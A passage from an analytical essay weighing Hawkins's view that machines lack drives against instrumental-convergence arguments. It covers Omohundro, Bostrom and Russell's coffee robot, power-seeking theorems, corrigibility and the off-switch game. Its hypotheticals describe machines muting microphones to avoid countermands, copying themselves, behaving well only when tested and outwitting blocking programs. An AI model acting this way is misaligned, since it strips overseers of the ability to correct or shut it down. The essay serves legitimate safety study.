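Some of his peers were already doubtful. In The Register's *Meet the man building an AI that mimics our neocortex*, published earlier that year, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, credited Hawkins with great insights into what the brain must be computing but called his algorithms "disappointing" so far. Hinton thought researchers should start with methods that worked and make them more like the brain where that helped. Hawkins replied that deep learning was not a theory of the brain and might be another dead end. Peter Norvig, Google's research director, took a middle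 position. He thought Hawkins was right to emphasise how things unfold over time, and expected others to do so more as they moved from still images to video.

The five years ended in December 2019. By then Hawkins and his colleagues had published the main papers on the Thousand Brains Theory, which could count if he meant only the outline of a theory. But in 2021 he still thought finishing the work would take a few years.

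In September 2025, nearly eleven years after the forecast, Leadholm and colleagues still described the research as early-stage. Monty could recognise 77 motionless objects. The project's stated aim is a system that can eventually do anything the human neocortex can, including language and long-term planning, and it would be unreasonable to expect the project to have achieved that by 2026.

In 2014 Hawkins greatly underestimated how much work remained, which is a reason to be less sure of his predictions about how the finished machine will behave. The missed deadline does not show that intelligence needs drives, though, and many researchers have misjudged how long their work would take.

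## The reply that almost any goal leads to self-preservation

Many people who disagree with Hawkins about danger accept his view that a machine need not feel hunger, fear or ambition. They argue that it may protect itself anyway, because it can't finish a task while it is switched off. If they are right, a machine can acquire a dangerous tendency even if its designers gave it only a task.

### The chess robot

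The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave talks on this argument in 2007 and published it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). His example is a seemingly harmless robot that plays chess. Omohundro says in the introduction that unless its designers take special precautions, the robot will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) summarizes the argument: a robot can't play chess while it is off, so if its goal is to play good chess, it should try to stay on.

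Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", but Hawkins uses the word for something with its own machinery, such as the circuits for hunger. Omohundro's drives require only a goal and the ability to work out what would help to reach it, and they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

Omohundro summarised his full argument in a ten-minute talk in March 2008 (*AGI-08 Talk*, 2009). He defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is and however engineers built the system. Such a system gains from improving itself, because an improvement helps it for the rest of its existence. It also gains from making its preferences consistent. Someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Francisco to Palo Alto, and Palo Alto to Berkeley could drive in circles forever, wasting petrol. Omohundro expects a self-improving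 machine to remove such flaws until it acts as if it gives every outcome a numerical value and picks the action with the highest expected value. He expects the machine to then protect those values from change. A chess robot, for example, would resist anyone who tried to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

The step to consistent preferences is the weakest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who otherwise builds on Omohundro's work, notes that an agent with inconsistent beliefs loses little if it never meets anybody who exploits them. But the argument about the off switch doesn't depend on this step, because a robot with inconsistent preferences about Californian cities can still work out that it can't play chess while it is off.

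*You can't get the coffee if you're dead* attaches two conditions to the argument: nobody has taken measures to prevent self-preservation, and the machine understands its situation well enough to connect its own shutdown with the failure of its task. An ordinary chess program fails the second condition because it considers only moves on a board. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) takes Omohundro's claim to be about the kind of AI systems that already existed, and dismisses the drives as fantasies. That is fair for ordinary chess programs, but Omohundro limited his claim to "sufficiently powerful" systems, though he did say that every design discussed at the 2008 conference could become one.

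The kind of machine Hawkins proposes is more likely to satisfy the second condition. He wants it to learn a rich model of the world, and a good enough model would include the machine itself, its power supply and the people who can disconnect it. By his definition, making the machine more intelligent means improving that model.

### Where Bostrom agrees with Hawkins

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends two theses. The first is the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which is close to Hawkins's definition.

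Bostrom warns, as Hawkins does, against expecting machines to have human motives. He quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on old science-fiction magazine covers that showed bug-eyed aliens carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists apparently assumed that aliens with a completely different evolutionary history would find the women attractive. Bostrom thinks an artificial mind could be stranger than an alien, because evolution would at least give an alien reasons to care about food, injury and offspring. A machine's only goal might be to count the grains of sand on a Philippine island or calculate the digits of pi.

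The orthogonality thesis therefore supports Hawkins's claim that a system can be intelligent without having drives of its own, if "drives" means the motives evolution gave animals. The thesis doesn't depend on the disputes about crocodiles and the neocortex, because it is about which minds are possible, not how brains evolved. It doesn't cover which minds are easy to build, although Bostrom thinks a machine with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to make than one with human values.

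Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, conflicts with Hawkins's claim that a machine will have dangerous drives only if designers put them in. Bostrom argues that some intermediate goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping the same final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He reasons that an agent whose goal extends some way into the future can usually do more to achieve it by surviving, even if the agent puts no value on survival for its own sake.

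Bostrom objects to Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner pull that a person's willpower might resist. He says people have no drive to fill in their tax returns, though doing so avoids trouble that would interfere with many of their other goals. Hawkins could fairly add that an engineer who searched the sand-counting machine for a survival instinct would not find one. The machine would protect itself only as long as that helped it count sand. That is good news for engineers, because an instrumental goal disappears once it stops being useful, whereas a dog stays hungry until it is fed.

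Both writers also describe exceptions. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, says that a machine facing shutdown may accept a change to its goals if the new ones preserve part of the old. For example, a chess robot that would otherwise be scrapped does better to agree to play checkers on weekdays. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that adopts the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it enough to make deals. The exceptions to "almost any goal" therefore include many situations as well as a few odd goals.

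### A judge that values only coffee

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, supplied the best-known version of the argument. His Scientific American article *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016) describes a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee, and which has a strong incentive to disable its off switch or even to kill anyone who might interfere. Russell calls the Hollywood idea of machines that spontaneously become evil "just silly". His lecture slides give the argument in three lines: the robot must fetch the coffee, it can't do so if it is dead, and therefore it must disable the switch.

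Byrnes applied this to Hawkins's design when he reviewed *A Thousand Brains* in 2021. He started with Hawkins's imagined conversation about the tigers, in which the neocortex offers plans and the old brain rejects the dangerous ones. Byrnes calls the part that approves or rejects plans the judge. He assumes the judge is a fairly simple program, because an intelligent judge would need motives too, and engineers would face the same problem again. He accepts that it could be a trained neural network instead, but doesn't know what examples anyone would train it on.

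Suppose the judge approves any plan that ends with the coffee fetched and rejects all others. The robot is on its way to the kitchen when it sees its owner coming to ask for tea instead. Its artificial neocortex predicts that the robot will hear the new order, its goal will change to tea, and the coffee will never arrive. The judge is still set to coffee, so it rejects this future just as the old brain rejected the tigers. The neocortex then suggests turning off the microphone. It predicts that this plan will end with the coffee fetched, so the judge approves it.

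Both parts have done what Hawkins says they should. The neocortex, which has no wishes, has described each future, and the judge has compared those futures with the goal its designers gave it. No one has added a rule telling the robot to ignore its second order. Hawkins thought such a machine was improbable because designers would have to build in the refusal, but in this example the robot refuses unless they build in something to prevent it.

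An example with invented numbers shows when the argument holds. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, the chance that its owner will cancel the order is 0.2, and turning off the microphone takes time and trouble worth 0.05. If the robot keeps listening, it fetches the coffee only when the owner doesn't cancel, so listening is worth 0.8. Turning off the microphone is worth 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, so the robot turns it off.

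The obvious remedy is to make obedience worth something too. Let *p* be the chance of a countermand, *c* the cost of muting, and *v* the value to the robot of obeying the new order. Listening is then worth (1 − *p*) + *pv* and muting is worth 1 − *c*, so listening is at least as good when

*v* ≥ 1 − *c*/*p*

With the numbers above, *v* must be at least 0.75. But it must not be much more than 1 either. If obeying a countermand is worth more than fetching the coffee, the robot gains by provoking one, for instance by setting off for the most expensive café in town. (This assumes that provoking its owner costs the robot nothing. If it has a cost, *v* can be slightly higher before the trouble starts.)

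| Case | Value of listening | Value of muting | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countermand has no value | 0.80 | 0.95 | Mutes |
| Obeying a countermand is worth 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.95 | Listens |
| Countermand has no value, but its chance is only 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.95 | Listens |
| Countermand has no value, but muting costs 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | Listens |

The last two cases show that a robot can pursue a single goal and still leave its microphone on, because muting it is not worth the trouble. Instrumental convergence therefore doesn't mean that every machine with a goal will resist its owner. Resistance depends on how likely interference is and what the machine would lose by resisting or gain by giving way.

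The safe values of *v* in the example run from 0.75 to 1, a range of width *c*/*p*. A more capable robot can presumably mute itself more easily, which lowers *c*. If *c* falls to 0.01, *v* must lie between 0.95 and 1, so the designers have to set it more precisely as the machine improves. They could aim for exactly 1, which would give the robot no preference between coffee and tea. That is easy with two drinks, but much harder when an owner tells a robot to stop halfway through building a house, because the value of obeying has to match the value of finishing the house, which changes as the work proceeds. Russell suggests instead giving the robot the goal of satisfying people but leaving it unsure what they want, so that it learns something useful when a person reaches for the switch.

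### Copies as insurance

The same reasoning leads to self-replication. Omohundro points out in his 2013 piece that a system can protect its goal against damage by making copies of itself and spreading them out, so that losing any one matters less. He expects the original to keep protecting itself too, because it is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's.

Suppose the robot is software and has a 0.2 chance of being erased before it can order the coffee. Without a copy, its chance of success is 0.8. If it puts a copy on another computer that faces a separate risk of the same size, the chance that both are erased and no coffee arrives is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Each copy subtracts 0.05 from the plan's value, so one copy raises that value from 0.8 to 0.96 − 0.05 = 0.91. A second copy would raise the chance of success to 0.992, but subtracting 0.10 for the two copies would lower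 the value to 0.892, so the robot makes only one.

Omohundro's chess robot would keep copying itself, as bacteria do. Its goal is to win as many games as possible, and each copy would add wins, so another is worth making whenever its wins are worth more than the computer it runs on. A machine with any unlimited goal like this has reason to keep making copies until it runs out of computers, while one with a limited task has reason to make only a few backups.

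Hawkins, who considers self-replication the real danger, assumed that a machine would not want to replicate unless someone designed it to. Omohundro's argument challenges that assumption, because an ordinary task can give a machine a reason to replicate, and a machine with general intelligence can work out how.

Designers could add a safety feature, as Hawkins recommends. Byrnes considers one that detects when a machine is copying its own code and blocks it. He would install it, particularly for the early period when the machine is still learning and might do harm by accident. But he doubts that it would stop a highly intelligent machine that had a reason to copy itself, since the blocking program would be far less intelligent than the machine. Hawkins's model for such features is the automatic brake in his car, which works partly because nothing in the road is trying to get around it. Byrnes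 thinks the block would be dependable only if the machine itself valued it, which would again require engineers to give the machine the right values.

### Why would anyone build such a machine?

Hawkins asks why anyone would design a machine that accepts one instruction and ignores the rest. Byrnes agrees that nobody sensible would give a robot an all-consuming desire for coffee. He thinks its designers should make it fetch the coffee unless told otherwise, or better, make it do what they want. But he worries that nobody knows how to install such a goal accurately. If designers can only install goals roughly, and most rough versions give the machine some reason to protect itself, even careful designers will sometimes build a machine that protects itself.

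He illustrates this with a machine that runs a company. Its owners, worried about lawsuits from shareholders, set its judge to favour only a higher share price. The machine makes good decisions for a year or two while it learns. It also works out how to break into the stock exchange and set the price to infinity, and copies itself across the internet so that nobody can undo the change. The story assumes an unusually capable machine and very inattentive owners, but the owners' mistake is ordinary. They chose a number that usually tracks what they want, and the machine found a way to raise it without giving them that.

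Hawkins's question is still a good one, because buyers and engineers would object long before a machine became powerful. Buyers would return a household robot that muted its microphone, and its makers would fix the fault or go out of business. People can learn from faults that appear in cheap, weak machines before they build powerful ones.

This works if the fault appears during testing. In the last row of the table, the penalty for muting is 0.30, perhaps because engineers are watching and will restart any robot that stops responding. The robot listens, passes its tests and goes to a customer's kitchen, where nobody is watching and the penalty is 0.05. It then mutes itself, although its goal has not changed. Bostrom makes the same point about a far more powerful machine, which might cooperate with people only while cooperation served its goal and then turn against them. Engineers can test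 under more realistic conditions, but they need to think of the conditions that matter, and a machine that recognises a test has a reason to behave well in it.

Hawkins's question is a good answer to the fear that designers will deliberately make a disobedient machine, but it only partly answers Omohundro's argument. It answers that argument fully if designers can specify what they want accurately or reliably catch their mistakes in time.

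### LeCun and Zador against Russell

Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who worked at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made a case like Hawkins's in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, they wrote, but AI systems did not go through it and did not need to evolve such an instinct. They noted that orangutans are intelligent and live mostly alone, that female orangutans do not seek dominance, and that dominance seems to be linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

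The evidence about orangutans supports the claim that intelligence does not create a wish to dominate, which Bostrom and Russell also accept. It gives little support to the further claim that machines won't protect themselves. A later review of the dispute, *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, points out that evolution producing a survival instinct doesn't mean that nothing else can. The reviewer credits the essay with one good point, that people choose a machine's objective and need not choose one that rewards seeking power. *The Selfish Machine* quotes the premise about natural selection to question it. Developers keep and build on the models that perform well, which is a kind of selection, although they select for usefulness rather than survival.

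When LeCun posted the essay on Facebook, Russell and several other researchers replied. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Russell described a toy model in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best plan always includes pressing the button. Russell called this a simple mathematical observation that needed no built-in emotions.

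The observation is correct, but "however small" holds only if pressing the button has no downside. In the notation used above, *c* is then zero, so muting is better than listening for any *p* above zero. Zador challenged this assumption. He questioned whether switching off the human was the best plan, since people might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. Killing people to get coffee, he said, was like answering "find two numbers that add up to 4" with 642 and −638, which is a solution but not a natural one. He is right that a real robot would have to consider the risks, and for a weak robot surrounded by strong people, they could easily outweigh the value of a cup of coffee.

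Zador then weakened his case by arguing that an all-powerful robot would have countless ways to survive without killing anyone, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that people are also trying to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off. Zador's objection is a reason to doubt that the robot would resort to murder, but not that it would have an incentive to stay on.

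LeCun listed five replies to Russell:

1. Once the coffee has arrived, the robot has no more reason to protect itself and people can turn it off.
2. It would be very stupid to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
3. Designers would include a way to add new terms to the objective when a problem appeared.
4. Physics limits any machine, and even a virus can kill something more intelligent than itself.
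5. A machine built only to stop a rogue machine would beat it, given similar computing resources.

The first reply is the most relevant to the argument, and short tasks are discussed separately below. The second repeats Hawkins's question. The fourth and fifth concern how much harm a machine could do once it resisted, as does Hawkins's point that it would have to control enough resources to defeat every human effort to stop it. They are reasons for hope, but a robot that would lose could still have every reason to resist. The fifth also requires people to build a powerful machine with weapons or something like them and to get its goals right. LeCun compared such machines to police with authority only over AI systems.

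The third reply assumes that a machine will let people change its objective, which Russell disputes. A robot has a reason to resist a new objective if it expects the change to stop it from fetching the coffee. LeCun pointed out that engineers can alter a machine's objective directly, which nobody can do to a child or a company. But they can do so only if they reach the machine before it has protected itself, or have set *v* well enough that it has no reason to resist.

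They then turned to Facebook. LeCun said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell said this proved his point, because LeCun had called it stupid to put the wrong objective into a very powerful system, and Facebook, which reached billions of people, had done it. LeCun thought the story unremarkable, because people had noticed bad effects and corrected them. Both were right about what happened. Skilled engineers chose a bad objective and later replaced it, but the system couldn't resist the change, so the case doesn't show what would happen with one that could.

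LeCun concluded that both sides might accept that nobody can foresee every consequence of a set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objectives. But he doubted that anyone would accidentally build a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity, with an objective nobody could modify. Yoshua Bengio, another deep-learning pioneer, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, whereas Russell was not, given what was at stake. If so, part of the dispute was about how much risk is tolerable, a question that facts about brains or machines cannot settle.

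LeCun also said that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones. This may be true of animals, but in a machine that only compares plans, an instrumental goal is as strong as the difference it makes to the final goal. In the coffee example that difference is 0.15, and it would be larger if the owner changed her mind more often.

### Tasks that end

LeCun's remark that the robot's self-preservation disappears with the coffee is a serious reply, and it is consistent with Bostrom's wording, which refers to goals that extend "some way into the future". The shorter the task, the fewer chances anyone has to interrupt it and the less a machine gains by preparing for interruptions. If a robot's goal covers only the next minute, and its owner is ten minutes away, muting has a downside and no benefit.

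The philosopher Maarten Boudry relies on a similar distinction in *What Does AI Want?*. He thinks people have been misled by using the word "goal" both for the standing drives of evolved creatures, which go with a sense of self, and for the narrow, short-sighted, context-dependent targets of digital systems. Narrowness alone doesn't answer Russell's argument, since his robot has one narrow target and no sense of self. Short-sightedness does answer it, but only as long as the systems remain short-sighted.

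Bostrom argues that even a limited goal can lead to unlimited activity. A machine that has to make 32 paper clips might make them and then keep checking that there are 32, gathering more resources for further checks. He adds that this happens only if checking has no relevant drawback. Suppose the machine is 99 percent sure it has made 32, and another check would make it 99.9 percent sure. That check adds 0.009 to the chance of success, and the next one adds 0.0009. If each check carries a penalty of 0.001, the machine checks once more and stops. A small penalty for using time or electricity therefore removes most of the problem, so long as the machine can't avoid it.

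*Stopping Superintelligence* discusses a related objection about machines designed not to mind being turned off, which Omohundro had passed on from the researcher Carl Shulman. The objection is that even a small doubt could stop such a machine from switching itself off. The paper replies that a properly built agent would need good evidence for its doubts. That seems right for a machine that weighs what it would lose by delaying, but less so for one that treats failure as so terrible that it would act on even the smallest doubt.

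Designers can already give machines short tasks, and a machine that does one job and then waits for the next has little reason to protect itself. But customers also want work that takes months or never ends. A robot told to fetch a coffee finishes in five minutes, while one told to keep the office supplied with coffee still has a reason to be running tomorrow. An engineer can divide long work into short tasks and have a person or another program choose each one. This keeps each task safe, but the person or program choosing the tasks now has the long-term goal, and if it is a program, the self-preservation argument applies to it.

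### Systems with no goals

A system that pursues no goals has no instrumental goals either, so the argument does not apply to it. HTM, Numenta's anomaly detector, is such a system. An artificial neocortex that only modelled the world and answered questions about it would be another, if one can be built. Hawkins fully answers the argument for these systems, and his comparison of the neocortex to a map describes them fairly.

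LeCun made a version of this reply about the AI of 2019. He said that developers train a system to meet an objective, and that the finished system then does its task without regard to that objective. He thought nobody had a good design for a machine that could devise new strategies for reaching an objective in the real world. This was a fair objection to treating image recognisers as coffee robots. Developers have since built agents that plan and act on computers for their users, so his description no longer covers the whole field. However, an agent's goal still need not be the reward it was trained on.

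Byrnes doubted that machines that only predict could solve very hard problems, or that people would be content with them. Customers want robots that do the work, and he thought that countries and companies would not agree to limit themselves to machines that predict unless someone proved beyond doubt that machines with goals would cause a catastrophe.

Hawkins wants such robots too. The ones he would send to Mars could not work from a series of five-minute tasks approved on Earth, because a radio message can take more than twenty minutes to arrive. They would need a goal that lasts for years and a good understanding of what could interrupt it, so they satisfy Omohundro's conditions better than almost any example Hawkins's critics have used.

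## Mathematical results on power-seeking and shutdown

Omohundro and Russell argued informally that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on. Other researchers have tried to prove it, using models that contain goals and choices but nothing like hunger or fear. If the proofs apply to real machines, Hawkins is wrong to say that a machine will have dangerous drives only if its designers put them in.

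### Counting reward functions

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process. In each of a finite number of states, the agent picks an action that leads to another state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function gives every state a number, and a discount rate sets how much the agent cares about later rewards. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues ask which actions are optimal for most of the reward functions an agent could have.

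Suppose a machine can either shut down for good or stay on and then choose one of three end states, A, B and C. Its reward depends only on where it ends up. Each of the four end states, including shutdown, has a reward drawn independently from the same distribution, with no ties. Each is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so the probability that staying on is best is 3/4. If staying on lets the machine choose among *n* end states, the probability is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 99 percent when *n* is 99.

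Turner and colleagues get a more general result by comparing each reward function with its rearrangements. If the four rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 3, there are 24 ways to assign them to the end states. Shutdown gets the 3 in six of these arrangements, and A, B or C gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues say that "most reward functions" favour staying on if, for every set of rewards, at least as many arrangements favour staying on as favour shutdown.

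The proof requires a symmetry in which the futures open to the agent after one action include a copy of those open after the other, with the states relabelled. In the small case, swapping the rewards of shutdown and A turns every reward function that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on, so at least as many reward functions favour staying on as favour shutdown. Many environments have this symmetry, because death is a single end state and staying alive leads to many. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into a ghost reaches one "game over" screen, while a player who avoids it can still reach thousands of other situations. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's own score.

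The size of the majority depends on the rewards. If three of the four end states are equally good and the other is worthless, staying on is strictly better in only one of the four possible arrangements, the one where shutdown is worthless. In the other three, the machine does equally well either way. A machine that can get its highest reward in many end states therefore often has no reason to resist shutdown.

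How far ahead the machine looks also matters. Turner and colleagues find that if it maximizes only the next reward, and the rewards are again independent and identically distributed, an action that leads to many later options is no more likely to be best than one that leads to few. This agrees with LeCun's point that a machine with a short task has little reason to protect itself.

The small case also assumes that staying on is free. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and preventing shutdown costs the machine *c*, staying on is better with probability

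*n*/(*n* + 1) − *c* + *c*ⁿ⁺¹/(*n* + 1)

A penalty of 0.25 lowers the probability from 0.75 to about 0.50 when there are three end states, and from 0.99 to 0.74 when there are 99. A penalty that removes the tendency in a simple test may therefore be too small in a setting with more options.

Turner and colleagues define power as how well an agent could do on average from a given state, across many reward functions. Gaining power is not always optimal. In one of their examples, the action that gives the agent more power is a detour for most reward functions. When rewards are uniformly distributed, it is optimal for only a third of them.

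### Why "most" does not mean "probably"

These theorems concern optimal policies in finite models where the agent can see the whole state. Turner and colleagues point out that in many real tasks the agent can see only part of the state, and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They say their results do not prove that superintelligent machines will seek power.

Later work dropped the assumption that agents behave optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) covers many decision procedures that can be aimed at different outcomes by changing their settings. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the idea to trained agents, but the prediction of power-seeking holds only insofar as an agent's learned behaviour optimises its training reward. The agent may have learned something else that happened to earn reward.

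The bigger gap is that counting reward functions doesn't predict what developers will build, because developers don't choose reward functions at random. In the small case, a designer who wants the machine to shut down can give shutdown the highest reward. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good reward functions, but say it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

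The count shows that a goal chosen at random would probably favour staying on. But designers don't choose goals at random, even when they choose the wrong one. Byrnes's imagined company rewarded its machine for a higher share price because that is close to what the owners wanted. Whether such a goal gives a machine a reason to resist shutdown depends on the goal itself, and nobody can work that out from *n*/(*n* + 1).

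### What Gallow grants and denies

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what a superintelligent machine would do if its desires really were random. He thinks it is fair to ask why an intelligent machine needs desires at all, which is close to Hawkins's view, but he sets that question aside.

Gallow proves that in a one-off choice between two actions, random desires are equally likely to favour either one. In the small case, staying on is favoured three times out of four because the machine can later choose between A, B and C. If a lottery made that choice instead, staying on would be worth the average of the three rewards. If the rewards are spread symmetrically around their mean, that average is as likely to fall below shutdown's reward as above it.

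Gallow therefore grants a bias towards actions that leave more choices for later. He also finds a bias towards actions that leave less to chance and, in many decisions, a bias towards keeping the same desires. He illustrates the last bias with a machine that will choose between two prizes but could first change its desires so that it would certainly pick the first. If it keeps its desires, it can pick whichever prize it now prefers. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the general principle that a rational agent must preserve its goals.

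He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or better thinking. In his example, a machine can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it survives a round, it gets the same choice again. A machine with random desires that settles on a whole plan in advance is much more likely to start playing than to take the safe option, because more of the possible plans begin with playing.

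The example proves that having more choices is not the same as staying alive. But being switched off is usually more like being caught by a ghost in Pac-Man than like playing Russian roulette, because it leaves the machine no further choices. Gallow's result is a good reason to reject the claim that a machine will always protect itself, but a weaker reason to expect a machine to accept shutdown.

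Gallow also objects to the step from "power would be useful" to "the machine will pursue power". He says a billion dollars would help him achieve his goals, but he is not trying to become a billionaire, because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar distinction, arguing that agents have several goals and will not always sacrifice the rest for one of them. Anyone predicting a catastrophe would have to show that a machine would accept the complete disempowerment of humanity in order to gain power.

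That is a fair demand on anyone who predicts a catastrophe. But Hawkins's claim about design could fail much less dramatically, as it does with the coffee robot that mutes its microphone.

### What Tarsney grants and denies

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), another philosopher, Christian Tarsney, finds more truth in the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. He describes an agent's situation by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery gives a probability for every outcome. In his simplest definition, an agent gains power when it can bring about every lottery it could before and some new ones. He proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the larger set than the smaller. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get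 it.

Survival usually fits this definition. A destroyed agent cannot influence anything, so it has only one lottery available. If the agent survives, it can roughly reproduce that lottery by doing nothing, and it also has other options. Tarsney admits that this is somewhat idealised.

In Gallow's model, a machine can care about the difference between being off and being on but idle. If it does, shutdown offers something that survival does not. Tarsney's assumption seems reasonable for a robot that cares only about coffee, but it fails for one that values obeying an order to switch off, which is the kind of machine careful designers would try to build.

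Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with random goals will tend to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A machine can either rule out one outcome and get each of the other three with probability 1/3, or get one outcome with probability 1/2 and each of the other three with probability 1/6. The table gives each option's expected value, counting a satisfactory outcome as 1 and an unsatisfactory one as 0.

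| What satisfies the machine | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Any of three outcomes | 1 | 5/6 |
| Only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The machine that is easy to please prefers to rule out the bad outcome, while the one that is hard to please prefers to make the good outcome more likely. Predicting the choice therefore requires knowing something about the machine's goals.

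This limits what the general argument can predict, but Tarsney makes an exception for machines with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would find that tempting unless they had to give up too much to try or already expected to do very well. He thinks the argument may predict relatively little in a world like the present one, where seeking power is risky and even the most powerful people have nothing close to absolute power.

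Hawkins said that a dangerous machine would need to control enough resources to defeat every human effort to stop it. On Tarsney's account, keeping such control out of reach both limits the damage and gives a machine less reason to seek it. Tarsney does not claim that real machines will have random goals, and he allows that their values may lead them to avoid power. But he says a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

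### Paying a machine to accept the button

If some machines have a reason to resist shutdown, designers can try to remove that reason. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though rational agents have an incentive to resist by default.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2014) announced a study of a machine with a shutdown button and gave the researchers' requirements for it. The machine should shut down safely when somebody presses the button, and should have no incentive to prevent or cause the press. It should also pass this behaviour on to any new subsystem it creates and keep it when it modifies itself. None of the proposals demonstrably met every requirement, and the researchers described the problem as "wide-open".

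One approach gives the machine a reward exactly equal to what it loses when somebody presses the button. In the coffee example, this means setting the value of obeying a new order at exactly 1. But the machine then does equally well whether or not the button is pressed, so it has no reason to maintain the button. If a wire comes loose and fixing it takes some effort, the machine will leave it loose. Designers would have to give the machine a separate reason to keep the button working.

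### A machine that is unsure what people want

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues start from a dispute much like the one over Hawkins's argument: whether an AI system has any reason to resist shutdown if nobody explicitly programs it to preserve itself. They agree with Omohundro that it does, and look for a goal that would make a machine leave its off switch alone.

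In their game, a robot aims to benefit a person but does not know whether its plan would be good or bad for her. It can carry out the plan without giving her a chance to stop it, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the plan is worth 10 to her and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If she knows which case is true and always decides correctly, she will stop the plan whenever it is bad, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the robot does best to leave the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be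 either good or bad.

The robot treats her decision as information. A lightning strike would also switch it off, but lightning is no more likely to strike when the plan is bad, so the robot would gain nothing by staying exposed to lightning.

Real people make mistakes. If the robot believes its plan is good with probability *p*, at least one half, and the person decides wrongly with probability *e* in either case, acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1) and waiting is worth 10(*p* − *e*). The robot does better to wait only when

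*e* < 1 − *p*

The robot will wait for a person only if that person is wrong less often than the robot expects to be wrong itself. A robot that is 60 percent sure it is right will wait for someone who makes mistakes up to 40 percent of the time. One that is 95 percent sure will wait only for someone who is wrong less than 5 percent of the time, and one that is certain will not wait for anyone who might be wrong. Refusing to wait can be sensible, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

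Later versions of the game relax its assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that, when the person has limited rationality, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies the case where the two sides have different information, in which even a sensible person will sometimes stop a good plan because she lacks a fact the robot has.

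A robot that is too unsure what people want cannot pick useful plans to propose, and this problem is worse when it has more plans to choose from. In the game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed from that source, and then decide for itself.

Both problems matter for Hawkins's kind of machine. Its model of the world would come to include what people want, so it would become more confident in its plans as it learned. Overruling people would do little harm if the machine were right, but a machine that was confident and wrong would disable its off switch just when people needed it.

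### Thornley's theorem and preferences that don't compare

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has worked out how hard it is for a rational agent to be neutral about its own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a theorem based on six assumptions. Three of them are that the agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available, that it prefers A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C, and that it plans by reasoning backwards from the end. If such an agent can influence the shutdown button, it will reliably prevent a press when it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and reliably cause a press when it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

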